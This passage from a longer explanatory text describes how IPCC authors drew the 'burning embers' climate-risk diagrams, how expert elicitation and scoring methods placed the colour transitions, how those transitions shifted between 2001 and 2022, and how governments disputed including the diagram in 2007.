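Marbaix and colleagues found that, across the whole sixth assessment cycle, about 40% of the transitions had high or very high confidence and about 15% had low confidence. Most of the low ratings were for the transition to very high risk. Almost all the very high confidence ratings were for the transition to moderate risk, where authors can rely on harm that has already happened. For the transitions to higher risk levels, they depend on projections of both climate and society, and researchers have published fewer studies of large warming.

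### Scoring coasts in the 2019 ocean report

The Special Report on the Ocean and Cryosphere, published in the same year, assessed the risks of sea-level rise differently. Eight experts also took part, but they made the scale more systematic instead of using anonymous rounds.

The team scored four types of coast: wealthy cities, large tropical farming deltas, towns on atolls and Arctic communities. It relied on well-documented places. For the cities these were New York, Rotterdam and Shanghai, and for the atolls Malé in the Maldives, South Tarawa in Kiribati and Fongafale in Tuvalu.

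The experts scored nine metrics, which covered three hazards (flooding, erosion, and salt entering soil and fresh water), the density of buildings and other assets, the degradation of natural buffers, and four kinds of response. The responses were engineered defences, restoring ecosystems, moving people and assets away, and limiting the sinking of the land. Each metric was scored for the present and for conditions in 2100 under sea-level rises of 43, 84 and 110 centimetres.

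Hazards and exposure added points, and responses subtracted them. The team divided the possible totals, from 0 to 75, into nine steps of colour, from undetectable to extremely high. In an invented example, an atoll town scores 50 points for its hazards and exposure. Modest defences might take off 5 points, leaving 45, while a full programme of defences, restoration and relocation might take off 25, leaving 25. The town would therefore have different colours in the two columns, one for each level of response.

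Scoring lets a critic dispute a particular score and see how the total changes, which the land report's consensus temperatures don't allow. But a number between 0 and 75 can look more precise than it is, because someone still had to decide how many points a given flood deserves and at what total yellow turns to red. Adding the points is also a simplification, because the IPCC treats risk as the result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability acting together. An empty coast would score points for flooding even though no one there could be harmed. This matters less for the inhabited coasts that the team chose. Zommers and colleagues accept that the link between the scores and actual risk needs further validation, and that several independent rounds would have recorded how far the experts differed.

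The scores also leave out changes in extreme sea levels from causes such as changing cyclones. The IPCC, which reused these columns in its 2023 Synthesis Report, notes this omission and says that such changes could raise the risk.

### How these methods compare with formal elicitation

Doctors and health agencies have long used expert elicitation to write clinical guidelines when trials are lacking. Climate researchers have used it to estimate quantities such as future sea-level rise. Reviews of the field have not found one method that is best for every purpose. The land report's procedure sits between Delphi and the Sheffield framework, and differs more from the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed:

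| Method | Private answers | Experts see the group's answers | Experts talk to each other | How a single result emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes, over several rounds | Yes | No | Statistical combination |
| Sheffield framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Statistical combination, then discussion |
| Classical Model | Yes | No | No | Combination weighted by test performance |
| 2019 land report | Yes, over two rounds | Yes | In the third round | Discussion until consensus |

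Cooke's method first tests the experts on calibration questions whose answers the organisers already know. The experts give a range for each answer. They score well if the true values fall within their ranges about as often as they should, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Their scores then determine how much weight their answers to the real question get.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Three experts place a threshold at 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0°C. With equal weights, the average is about 2.2°C. If the test gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is:

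(0.6 × 1.5) + (0.3 × 2.0) + (0.1 × 3.0) = 1.8°C

The minority view still counts, but it gets less weight because its holder did worse on questions with known answers. The experts don't have to persuade each other, and no one loses influence by being tired or junior in a meeting.

Cooke's method would be difficult to apply to a whole column. Performance weighting works best for quantities that someone could eventually measure, such as how much ice Greenland will lose by a certain year. No one could measure where high risk starts, because that depends on what people count as severe, and a good score on questions about ice or crop yields doesn't make someone a better judge of that. However, IPCC authors could use Cooke's method for the measurable estimates behind a column and still use discussion to decide which colours those estimates justify.

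### Uneven practice in the 2022 report

By the 2022 impacts report, the IPCC was using expert elicitation for the reasons for concern as well as for the land report's diagrams. The chapter that covers them, *Key Risks Across Sectors and Regions* by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, has a supplement with a section on the elicitation method. Several people who wrote the chapter had also written the 2020 history of the diagram, which recommended formal elicitation.

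For the Europe chapter, experts extended the approach to adaptation. They rated individual measures as low, medium or high in effectiveness, using the literature and several rounds of collective judgment, and then worked out how combinations of measures would reduce each risk. *Adaptation pathways for effective responses to climate change risks* (Muccione, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2024) describes the chapter's sequences of measures. It finds that these can lead to very different futures as warming increases, for instance in how Europe responds to sea-level rise, and that a measure against one risk can worsen another, such as water scarcity.

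To draw a column for a high level of adaptation, the experts must therefore also judge how well the measures work before they can decide where the colours change. The Europe team drew no high-adaptation columns for ecosystems on land or in the sea, and Marbaix and colleagues suggest that too little is known about how far people can help nature adapt.

Embers diagrams were harder to produce for other chapters. The Central and South America chapter included one in its second draft but not in the final version, and the replies to reviewers attribute the removal to difficulties in carrying out the elicitation method. A paper on mountains within the same report estimates the level of some risks but has no columns, because the evidence was not considered good enough. Stricter methods leave gaps like these, though for mountains, leaving a gap is probably more honest than drawing a column without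 enough evidence.

The records also vary from chapter to chapter. The IPCC's supplement to the Technical Summary lists the sections, tables and figures behind individual columns, so a reader who doubts the column for tree mortality knows where to look. But Marbaix and colleagues report that some author teams, including the Europe chapter's, tied their evidence explicitly to each transition, while others, such as the health chapter's, discussed the risks and presented the columns more separately. In some cases a reader would need unpublished records of the elicitation to find out why a colour changes where it does.

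### Inconsistency and hidden disagreement

In 2016 Michael Oppenheimer, Christopher Little and Roger Cooke criticised the IPCC's use of expert judgment as "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports" (quoted by Zommers and colleagues). Oppenheimer had himself worked on the 2014 assessment of the reasons for concern. Other critics have asked the IPCC to show the full range of its experts' judgments, including any disagreements, and to combine those judgments more formally with numerical models.

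The newer procedures only partly resolve the complaint about inconsistency. In the land report, the same eight people applied the same steps to every column. But the ocean report used a different method in the same year, and practice still varied by chapter in 2022. These differences could affect the colours. At 3°C of warming, a large share of the regional risks rated very high are in Australia and New Zealand. Marbaix and colleagues think this may reflect the region's many vulnerable species and ecosystems, but they can't rule out that its chapter authors judged risks differently from other chapters' authors.

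The improvement on *opacity* is larger. Readers of the land report can look up the studies, the protocol and the agreed temperatures, none of which the 2001 chapter offered in such a form. Private written answers also guard against what the economist described, because a group's own records will show if it publishes columns with more red than it agreed on. But a record of the evidence doesn't fully explain a transition. Marbaix and colleagues point out that a transition produced by elicitation may not have a single explanation, because the experts can agree on a temperature for different reasons.

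The new procedures have done least about *hidden dissent*. The first two rounds of the land report showed how far the experts disagreed, as the critics had asked. The third round reduced this to one range and one confidence level per transition, and policymakers see only those. A low confidence level may reflect disagreement, but it can equally mean that the experts agreed the evidence was poor. Showing the second-round answers beside each finished column would let readers tell which, and the organisers already have the data.

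The choice of experts is another weak point. In the land report, all eight had helped write the report whose evidence they were judging. They knew the literature well but might not notice what it left out. Zommers and colleagues want a wider range of experts, citing research that found mixed groups can outperform uniform ones, which are more prone to groupthink and overconfidence.

It is also unclear how much the structure improved the results. Zommers and colleagues say only that it "may have" reduced bias, and many of them helped to produce the reports they were reviewing. A stronger test would give the same evidence to two separate panels and compare the temperatures they chose for each transition. A difference of half a degree, for example, would show how much the placement depends on who was asked.

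### Proposals for the seventh assessment

Researchers have proposed changes for the next round of reports, but these are not IPCC decisions. Zommers and colleagues recommend that authors publish the protocol beforehand, use the same thresholds across chapters, and let someone who is neither a chapter author nor a participant lead the discussion. They also suggest combining the two 2019 methods, so that experts score the drivers of risk, as in the ocean report, but in independent rounds before they meet. They think this could help with subjects such as human wellbeing and security, where harm is hard to link to a particular temperature.

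Marbaix and colleagues propose that authors record what each column covers and why each transition lies where it does during the elicitation, while the reasons are fresh. They also want authors to reassess risks from earlier reports using the same definitions, so that a change in colour is more likely to reflect new evidence than a new method. A draft online tool already helps combine experts' answers, and they propose extending it to the other stages. Outside the IPCC, Magnan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The value of structured expert judgment to help assess climate adaptation* for using similar methods to judge whether societies are adapting, where quantitative indicators have been prominent.

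The procedure takes time, and IPCC authors have little of it. They work across many time zones with few meetings and limited funds, and must keep drafts confidential. The Central and South America team couldn't make the procedure work, so its chapter has no diagram. A stricter standard without more support could leave more regions without one.

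## Calculations made from the colours

Each column of an embers diagram can be reduced to a few temperatures, which researchers have used as data for calculations. They have compared columns across reports to see whether the assessed risk has grown. Two climate scientists used the 2001 columns to calculate a probability of dangerous climate change. More recently, researchers have replaced the colours with numbers and combined more than a hundred columns. All of these calculations require assumptions beyond what the colours show.

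### Comparing the columns across reports

*Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Smith, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) shows the 2001 columns beside an updated version that was not included in the 2007 report. Joel Smith was the first author of both this paper and the 2001 chapter. The update keeps the 2001 colours and temperature scale, so readers can compare the two versions directly. The temperatures below are in degrees above the 1990 level, and adding 0.6 gives the warming since pre-industrial times.

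| Reason for concern | Red appears, 2001 | Red appears, 2009 update | Yellow appears, 2009 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 1–2°C | About 1°C | By 0°C |
| Extreme weather events | 1–2°C | Just below 1°C | About 0°C |
| Distribution of impacts | 2–3°C | 1–2°C | Below 1°C |
| Aggregate impacts | 2–3°C | Just above 2°C at most | About 1°C |
| Large-scale singular events | Above 4–5°C | About 2.5°C | About 1°C |

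Every column turns red at a lower temperature in the update. The largest drop, about 2°C, is for large-scale singular events. The 2007 assessment had found, with medium confidence, that warming of 1–4°C above 1990 levels would at least partly melt the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia. That could add 4–6 metres or more to sea level. Smith and colleagues started the red at 2.5°C because it is the midpoint of this range. A more cautious team could have used the same evidence to start it at 1°C.

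The aggregate column was hard to place because its position depends on what is being added up. Studies of market effects had begun to find smaller net benefits from slight warming, which supported a start just above 2°C. Counting the people harmed could justify a lower start. One estimate was that less than 1°C of further warming would reduce water supplies for 0.4 to 1.7 billion people.

Another way to compare the two versions is by the average midpoint between moderate and high risk, which fell from 2.85°C in 2001 to 1.5°C in the update. Zommers and colleagues cite these figures without giving the baseline. It is probably 1990, because the updated red temperatures in the table average about 1.6°C on that scale. If so, the average fell from about 3.5°C to 2.1°C above pre-industrial levels.

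The column for large-scale singular events continued to change after 2009. These temperatures are in degrees above pre-industrial levels:

| Version | Where the risk becomes high |
|---|---|
| 2001 | About 5.5°C |
| 2009 update | Red begins at about 3.1°C |
| 2014 | Yellow turns to red between 1.6 and 4.0°C, with the halfway point at 2.8°C |
| 2018 | Below 2°C |

The rows don't all describe the same point in the transition, so the exact size of each step is uncertain. Comparing midpoints avoids this problem. The 2023 Synthesis Report shows the 2014 and 2022 columns side by side, with lines joining the midpoints of their transitions from moderate to high risk. Both sets assume little or no adaptation, according to the IPCC's description of the data (2025). Several transitions moved by roughly 1°C between the two assessments.

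Zommers and colleagues describe the columns for unique and threatened systems and for the distribution of impacts as relatively stable across several reports. For the distribution column, this can only be true of the later reports, because the 2009 update had already lowered its red by about a degree. Even where the colours did not change, new studies could raise the authors' confidence. Between 2007 and 2014, for example, researchers learned more about how warming and acidification together damage coral.

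The extreme weather column moved slightly the other way in 2014, to higher temperatures. Small differences from the 2001 version mean little because that version used whole degrees.

### Why the transitions moved

New evidence, changed definitions, different authors and different baselines could all have moved the colours. Baselines are the easiest to rule out as a major cause, because corrections to past warming and errors in reading old figures are each only about 0.1°C. Neither can explain a fall of 1°C, let alone the fall of more than 3°C in the column for large-scale singular events.

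The changes in definition probably partly offset the trend towards lower temperatures. The attribution requirement added in 2014 tends to raise the temperature at which yellow starts, and the test for red became, if anything, stricter than the loose wording of 2001. The 2009 update, in which the colours in all five columns moved to lower temperatures, used the 2001 colour scheme, although with clearer criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities mattered.

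The evidence itself had changed a good deal. Smith and colleagues cite more observed harm from the warming so far, greater confidence in projections, better knowledge of which groups and regions are vulnerable, and growing evidence that modest warming could commit the world to very large impacts over centuries.

Some of the new evidence was about society rather than the climate. The European heatwave of 2003 killed tens of thousands of people, and Hurricane Katrina caused severe damage in the United States two years later. Both suggested that even rich countries were less able to cope than researchers had assumed. Findings like these can lower the temperature of a transition even when weather projections stay the same.

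Evidence about ice sheets continued to accumulate after 2009. According to Zommers and colleagues, observations since the 2014 assessment suggest that the West Antarctic ice sheet is already in the early stages of an instability. The 2018 Special Report also considered a slowdown in the Atlantic's overturning circulation and the Southern Ocean's role in absorbing carbon.

The effect of changing authors is harder to measure, because nobody has asked an earlier team to judge the later evidence. Joel Smith worked on both the 2001 and 2009 versions, which is weak evidence that the first fall was not just due to new authors judging differently. The column for large-scale singular events then moved in the same direction under several later teams, which would be surprising if personal judgment were the main cause. However, these teams shared some members and knew the earlier results.

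The repeated falls in the transition temperatures also suggest that the first diagram was biased. If the 2001 temperatures had been unbiased best guesses, new evidence should have raised them about as often as it lowered them. Instead, the temperatures fell in all five columns at the first revision, and in several columns again later. The columns share much of their evidence, so these falls are a weaker sign of bias than five independent results would be. But they are consistent with the view of some team members, who later called the 2001 transitions too conservative.

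New science is the best-supported explanation for the large falls. A shift of a few tenths of a degree could come from any of the four causes.

### From red columns to a probability of danger

In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider of Stanford University used the 2001 diagram to estimate the probability of "dangerous anthropogenic interference", which the climate convention commits governments to prevent. Schneider and Lane (2005), in *Much Has Been Learned*, a history of models that combine climate and economics, describe the calculation. Its main steps were:

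1. Read off the temperature at which each of the five columns turns red.
2. Assume that passing each of these temperatures adds 20% to the probability that the warming is dangerous. This gives a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that danger has begun by any given temperature.
3. Choose a point on the curve as the threshold for danger. The main threshold was the median, where the probability reaches 50%.
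4. Run a climate-economy model many times with different assumptions, and count the share of runs in which warming passes the threshold by 2100.

The second step calculates the probability of danger as the share of columns that have turned red. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five columns turn red at 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5 and 5°C. At 2.5°C of warming, two of the five have turned red, so the probability of danger is 40%. At 4°C, four have turned red, so the probability is 80%.

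For the real columns, *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) gives a median of 2.85°C above the temperatures of the time, with a 90% interval from 1.45 to 4.65°C. The median is roughly 3.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The European Union had already adopted a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels, or about 1.4°C on the scale used here, just below the bottom of the interval.

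The fourth step used DICE, a simple climate-economy model by William Nordhaus. A major uncertainty in any such model is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC had long given a range of 1.5–4.5°C without saying which values were more likely. Mastrandrea and Schneider therefore drew values for climate sensitivity from three published probability distributions. They first ran the model without climate policy.

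They then also varied the economic damage from warming. In these runs the model set a carbon tax by balancing that damage against the cost of cutting emissions. The median tax was over $50 per ton of carbon by 2010 and over $100 by 2050. With the tax, the probability of passing 2.85°C fell significantly for two of the three distributions.

In further runs, they related the probability of danger directly to the size of the carbon tax in 2050. Under mid-range assumptions, the best policy in the model reduced that probability from about 45% with minimal controls to near zero.

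This result depends heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future cost counts than the same cost today. Schneider and Lane give the example of climate damage that will cost $1 billion in 200 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that damage counts as about $137 million today. At 6%, it counts as less than $9,000, so preventing it has almost no value in the model.

The runs with high carbon taxes used a discount rate of about 1%. At about 6%, the tax was roughly a tenth as large, and the policy reduced the probability of danger by only around 10%. Economists disagree about the right rate partly because it depends on how much the present generation owes to later ones, which is an ethical question.

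### Whether five colour changes can support a probability

The 45% is the probability that warming will pass 2.85°C by 2100, given the model and the estimates of climate sensitivity. Scientists can improve this figure as they learn more about the climate. Treating it as the probability of danger also requires the claim that danger starts at 2.85°C, which is based on the colours and the rule of 20% per column.

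The rule depends on the number of columns. With the three lines of evidence in the early drafts, each would have added 33%. Splitting extreme weather into heat and storms would have counted extremes twice. The columns also overlap. Schneider and Mastrandrea call them "semiindependent", and coral bleaching in a hot year could affect both of the first two.

Schneider and Mastrandrea understood the curve as a measure of opinion. They argued that as warming passes more of the red thresholds, more people will see it as dangerous by their own standards. This makes the 20% easier to interpret, but they did not ask people what they considered dangerous. They described the average as the simplest way to add up the columns, not as their preferred definition, and wanted anyone who combined the columns differently to state the weights.

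Other weights can give very different answers. A citizen of a small island state might care most about unique and threatened systems, while a rich country in the middle latitudes might worry mainly about large-scale singular events. Schneider and Mastrandrea calculated a separate curve for each case, in degrees above the temperatures of the time:

| Basis for judging danger | Median threshold | 90% interval |
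|---|---|---|
| All five columns, equally weighted | 2.85°C | 1.45–4.65°C |
| Unique and threatened systems only | 1.2°C | 0.3–2.1°C |
| Large-scale singular events only | 4.15°C | 3.0–5.3°C |

The intervals for the two single columns do not overlap. Someone who worries about several risks at once might choose a threshold below all of these medians, because the risks add up.

The single-column curves are based on a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its median is the temperature at which yellow turns to orange, and its standard deviation is half the difference between that temperature and the one at which yellow starts. For example, if yellow started at 1°C and turned orange at 2°C, the standard deviation would be 0.5°C. This method treats the blur between colours as a statistical spread, although the blur can also mean that harm increases steadily with warming.

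The probability of danger also changes greatly when experts revise the diagram. At a little over 2.5°C above the 1990 level, the 2001 columns give a probability below 50%. In the 2009 update, all five columns have turned red by about that temperature, so the same rule would give a probability of 100%. Schneider and Mastrandrea expected such a revision, noting that newer research placed the thresholds for some ice sheets lower than the 2001 column did.

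Five colour changes are too few to support a percentage probability of danger. They are more useful for comparing policies when the result holds across many possible thresholds. In their 2005 paper, Schneider and Mastrandrea compared paths to stabilising greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 or 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. On some paths, concentrations first rose 100 parts per million above the target, peaking in 2100. This temporary overshoot could significantly raise the probability of passing a threshold for danger, even though the eventual warming was the same. They asked readers to take the method seriously but not the numbers literally.

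### A risk index from 0 to 3

The many columns drawn since 2018 cover risks that range from heat deaths to the loss of sea ice, and researchers have needed a way to summarise them. One method turns the risk levels into numbers, with 0 for undetectable, 1 for moderate, 2 for high and 3 for very high. Values in between represent transitions, so a column halfway from moderate to high scores 1.5. A 2015 report under the climate convention applied this index to the reasons for concern. In 2021 a team led by Alexandre Magnan used it to combine columns from the IPCC's recent Special Reports, and Marbaix and colleagues extended it to the whole sixth assessment cycle.

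An invented example with five risks at 2°C of warming shows how the index works. The third column of the table uses the standard scale. The fourth uses a scale with growing steps, in which a high risk counts four times as much as a moderate one.

| Risk | Level | Equal steps | Growing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop losses | Undetectable | 0 | 0 |
| River floods | Moderate | 1 | 1 |
| Heat deaths | High | 2 | 4 |
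| Coastal floods | High | 2 | 4 |
| Coral loss | Very high | 3 | 9 |
| **Mean** | | **1.6** | **3.6** |
| **Median** | High | **2** | **4** |

The mean is 60% of the way from moderate to high on the standard scale and 87% on the other, although none of the risks has changed. The mean depends on the assumption that each step up the scale is equally bad, which the definitions of the levels do not support. Marbaix and colleagues accept that any choice of scale is partly arbitrary.

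A mean also lets low risks offset high ones. One undetectable risk and one very high risk average 1.5, the same as one moderate and one high. The 2001 chapter raises a similar objection to adding up gains and losses across the world.

The median is the middle value when the risks are put in order, so it depends mainly on their ranking. In the example it is "high" on both scales. The size of the steps matters only if the middle risk is partway through a transition, or if two middle values have to be averaged. But the median can miss changes among the worst risks. If coastal floods rose from high to very high, the median would stay the same.

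Both measures work poorly near the top of the scale because the index can't go above 3. In the real data, more than a tenth of the risks have reached the "very high" level by 2 to 2.5°C, and further increases in them don't affect the mean. This is reasonable for harms that can't get worse, such as the extinction of a species, but other harms continue to grow. The index also adds no information about how risks interact, and communities may disagree about which risks matter most.

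### What the 2025 database contains

Marbaix and colleagues' database comes with an online tool, the Climate Risks Embers Explorer, which lets users search the columns and display them side by side. The database has all the numbers needed to redraw every column, but only some columns have a full description of the risk and an explanation of each transition.

The main analysis uses 121 columns from the sixth assessment cycle. It omits the reasons for concern, which are already summaries, and the versions that assume high adaptation. The database covers some subjects far better than others. When the team sorted the columns into the IPCC's eight groups of key risks, 54 fell under ecosystems and only six under infrastructure, although some columns in other groups also involve infrastructure damage.

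The best-known result is that the median risk goes from moderate at 1.5°C of warming to high by 2°C for the columns in regional chapters, and by 2.3°C for those that assess systems worldwide. Individual risks vary around this median: about a third are already at least halfway from moderate to high at 1.5°C, and some stay low well beyond 2.3°C.

The mean rises by about one level per degree of warming at around 1.5 to 2°C, roughly half as fast as the median. The 2015 report gives the same rate for the mean, calculated from the 2014 columns.

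The regional and global results differ more at higher temperatures. Half of the regional risks begin to move from high to very high above 2.5°C and reach very high at around 3.2°C, while the global median stays closer to high. This may be partly because a risk that is high in several regions is counted several times in the regional set but only once in the global one. Regional authors may also have focused on the risks that are worst in their own area.

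The sample is not representative. Most authors drew columns only for risks they had selected as severe, which raises the average. The ocean columns lower it, because they include places such as the deep seabed, where severe harm is unlikely except under high emissions. Some authors also divided their chapter's subject into many columns and others into few. When the team gave every chapter the same total weight, the results barely changed.

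That test cannot correct for the regions without columns, such as Asia and South America, or for the small number of risks assessed in Africa. Many of these places are highly vulnerable and have already suffered large impacts, so a missing column does not imply low risk. Marbaix and colleagues do not know whether fuller coverage would change the results. "Half of the assessed risks" therefore does not mean half of the world's risks.

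They also compared their results with the IPCC's own columns for the distribution of impacts and for aggregate impacts, and found the two sets quite close. This helps check whether those two columns reflect the more detailed assessments. It is weaker evidence that the temperatures are right, because both sets come from the same reports and rely on much of the same research.

The database also gives a rough estimate of what adaptation could achieve. For human systems and the services people get from ecosystems, high adaptation lowers the median risk at 2°C from high to moderate. It delays the start of the transition to high risk by about 0.5°C of warming and the end by about 1°C.

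But the columns with high adaptation form a different and smaller set, and only about half of them cover the full range of warming. Some stop at 2°C because they assume a society that also cuts its emissions, so warming never goes higher. When columns drop out, an average can shift even though no individual risk has changed, which is why the global mean has small kinks at around 2.5, 3 and 3.5°C.

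Averages also hide large differences within a single subject. At 2°C, the risks to ocean ecosystems range from undetectable for cold-water corals and deep-sea vents to very high for warm-water corals. Marbaix and colleagues therefore also plot each risk separately at 1.5, 2 and 2.5°C. Without extra adaptation, several risks are already at roughly the high level at 1.5°C, including unstable food supplies, coastal flooding and desertification linked to water scarcity in drylands.

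## Disputes with governments over including the diagram

Government delegates must agree on a Summary for Policymakers by consensus, so a few determined delegations can keep a figure out of it. In 2007 delegates left out an updated embers diagram, and its authors published it in a scientific journal two years later. Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter behind the diagram, blamed four countries that depended on fossil fuels. Other accounts of the meetings support only part of his claim and suggest that the authors weakened their case by proposing the figure very late.

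### Opposite complaints in 2001

The American and German governments both criticised the draft chapter behind the 2001 diagram, but for opposite reasons. A reviewer for the US government called the evidence on the possible impacts of climate change "very speculative" and asked the authors to restate the chapter's goal. The reviewer thought the goal implied that scientists knew enough about the link between greenhouse gas concentrations and impacts to inform policymakers, and therefore enough to recommend policies.

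The authors had tried to inform governments without making recommendations, by leaving them to decide how much harm was too much. The American comment suggests that this is hard to do, because a chart that shows serious harm at a certain temperature gives readers a reason to stay below it.

The German reviewer thought the draft made harm look too distant. Coral was already bleaching and glaciers were retreating, so the reviewer asked why the authors said substantial harm would begin only after another 1–2°C of warming. The same reviewer made the complaint about black-and-white copies.

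The authors could not have satisfied both governments by moving the colours. Starting the yellow at a lower temperature would have made the figure look more alarming to an American reviewer who already found the evidence weak. The authors did not change the diagram in response to the German comments, and governments approved it for the 2001 summary.

### A late update to the 2007 report

In 2004 the IPCC asked the next chapter team to update the reasons for concern and to assess "key vulnerabilities" to climate change. The team revised the text first, so the second draft, which went to governments for review, still contained the 2001 diagram. Australia's government called the diagram helpful and suggested printing an updated version beside it. The team replied that they could defend their written discussion, but implied that a new figure would have to wait for the findings of the whole assessment.

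Sixteen governments sent 274 comments on the chapter. The United States sent 39% of them and wrote more than half of the words. Its comments averaged 60 words and often challenged the chapter's concepts. Pakistan sent 8%, averaging 16 words each. Smaller countries, which had fewer staff for this work, mostly corrected the language or asked for more attention to local ecosystems and vulnerabilities.

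One American reviewer wrote that the chapter strayed into "normative policy judgements" and that the authors should significantly rewrite or delete it. The reviewer objected to any attempt to say which impacts counted as dangerous interference with the climate. The authors answered that they had taken care to separate scientific judgments from value judgments, and that their mandate required them to address the term. An American comment also quoted a 2003 speech in which Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, warned authors to leave the definition of dangerous climate change to others.

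Other governments also wanted a clear line between science and values, but they disagreed about where it should be. France joined the United States in objecting to a statement that ethical, moral or religious arguments may inform value judgments. China and Finland praised a statement that scientific arguments alone cannot define dangerous interference, and China asked the authors to keep it.

The European Union's limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels caused a similar argument. A graph in the draft showed the probability of passing this limit under different emissions, and its label described the limit as the EU's threshold for dangerous interference. Australia asked the authors to remove the EU's name because the limit was a political judgment as well as a scientific one. They agreed and relabelled the limit a "representative threshold of 1.4°C", which is the same temperature measured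 from 1990. Germany wanted more coverage of impacts below 2°C, partly because politicians were discussing that limit. The authors declined, saying that individual policy goals were outside the chapter's scope.

A small group of American authors with earlier links to the diagram decided over dinner to propose an update. It was too late in the process to add it to chapter 19, so they planned to offer it only for the Summary for Policymakers. This gave opponents a procedural argument, because the summary must match the chapters. Chapter 19 discussed the same risks in words, but it had no updated figure that reviewers had seen and delegates could compare with the new one.

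### The Brussels session in April 2007

Working Group II met in Brussels from 2 to 6 April 2007 to approve its summary. The most detailed public account is *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows environmental negotiations. The delegates planned to finish on Thursday, but they didn't reach the last two of the summary's five sections until after 10 p.m. that evening, and they worked through the night until 10 a.m. on Friday.

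Germany, Austria and Spain asked for the embers diagram in plenary, the full meeting of all delegations. On Wednesday morning, a smaller group working on tables of impacts discussed the authors' update. Switzerland called the diagram too vague. Italy supported it because policymakers knew the figure from the previous assessment. The United States asked for time to consider it and proposed putting it in the Synthesis Report, which governments would approve that November. Spain wanted to keep it in the summary and pointed out that the two documents had different audiences. On Thursday the working group agreed to leave the diagram out. The Bulletin's report gives no reasons for the decision and doesn't name anyone who spoke on Thursday.

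Delegates also cut much other material that week. They left out a map of changes in water runoff because they could not agree on it. They dropped a table of regional impacts after spending two hours on Africa alone, and later a table of options for adaptation. They also removed a list of the systems, sectors and regions that climate change was likely to affect most. The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia, had asked for this, saying that the list repeated other parts of the summary and that time was short. Germany, France, Canada, Sudan, Japan and several others wanted to keep the list, and France complained that one or two delegations could get text removed.

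Governments needed most of the week to agree on another table that related impacts to temperature, whereas they dropped the embers diagram a day after first discussing it. The table listed impacts on water, ecosystems, food, coasts and health at 1 to 5°C of warming above the 1980–1999 average. A contact group, a small group that works on one disputed item, met five times and went through at least eight drafts. Delegates disagreed over whether to use more, fewer or different colours. Saudi Arabia, China, Russia and Libya opposed a section showing how much warming to expect under different emissions scenarios, and the group removed it. Delegates also removed the box on singular events but kept the rest of the table.

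Delegates also argued about Article 2 of the climate convention. The authors had designed the diagram to help readers interpret this article. A draft sentence said that assessing key vulnerabilities could help decision makers identify the levels and rates of climate change that might cause dangerous interference under Article 2. The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia, asked to delete the sentence. Russia, Belgium, Austria, the United Kingdom and others opposed the deletion. A lead author of the report pointed out that the working group's mandate specifically included Article 2, and Russia supported the author.

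The two sides could not agree, so they accepted a British proposal to say that the assessment would help decision makers respond appropriately to the risks of climate change. The new wording did not mention the convention and omitted the summary's clearest reason for including a chart of the temperatures at which risks become serious.

### A second attempt in November 2007

When the United States proposed moving the diagram, the diagram's supporters had another chance. Before the Synthesis Report session in Valencia, Spain, three governments and the European Community asked in writing for the diagram to be updated. Their requests are in the IPCC's *Collated comments from Governments and Organizations on the final draft Synthesis Report* (2007).

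Spain argued that a new version would let policymakers see how the findings had changed since 2001. Germany wanted the old and new versions shown side by side, and described the original as one of the most widely used figures from the previous Synthesis Report. The European Community thought an update would make the report significantly more valuable to policymakers. Belgium sent in the version the authors had proposed in Brussels, with a caption, and offered to give up another figure to make room for it. It argued that the diagram merely illustrated the text and contained nothing the assessment had not already covered.

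The United States and China wanted to cut even the text. The United States said the authors had not clearly defined "key vulnerability", which could mean a low-lying island, a flood or the breakup of an ice sheet. The chapter listed seven criteria, but the United States asked how many a vulnerability had to meet. It also asked the authors to delete the detailed discussion of the reasons for concern, arguing that it repeated the report's tables. China objected to a statement that risks were now larger at lower temperature increases, which it said overestimated the harm from slight warming.

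The American question about the criteria was reasonable, whatever its motive. The authors had published a list of things to consider but no rule for combining them, and the chapter did not show how a given set of findings led to a given temperature. IPCC authors later tried to fix this problem with formal elicitation.

A contact group on the reasons for concern met seven times in Valencia between Monday and Thursday, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *27th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-27)* (2007). The United States questioned the group's mandate and argued that the section did not follow the outline governments had agreed on in 2004. Austria, Germany, Belgium and the United Kingdom defended the section as relevant to policy.

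Belgium again asked for a figure showing how the reasons for concern had changed. The Bulletin reports that this time the authors objected, saying such a figure would be difficult to produce. It doesn't explain their objection, which is puzzling because Belgium had already submitted a finished version. The authors may have doubted that they could defend every colour change to a full meeting within a few days. The delegates instead agreed to use an existing figure about the risks to ecosystems at different levels of warming, on the grounds that it covered the same point. It did so only partly, because most of the reasons for concern are not about ecosystems.

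After informal talks, delegates did keep a reference to Article 2 in the text, which they had been unable to agree on in Brussels. They also approved a statement that the five reasons for concern were stronger than in the 2001 assessment. The 2007 Synthesis Report therefore contains the main conclusion of the updated diagram without including the diagram itself.

### Publication in a journal

A group made up mostly of the chapter's authors then tried to publish the update as a scientific paper. After the critical reviews from *Nature* and *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2009, with Joel Smith as first author.

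Scientists reviewed the figure before publication, but governments never approved it. The authors defended it by saying that their judgments had already passed IPCC review and government approval. That is true of the written findings, including the finding that the reasons for concern had become stronger, but not of the exact temperatures at which the new columns change colour.

### Conflicting accounts of who opposed the figure

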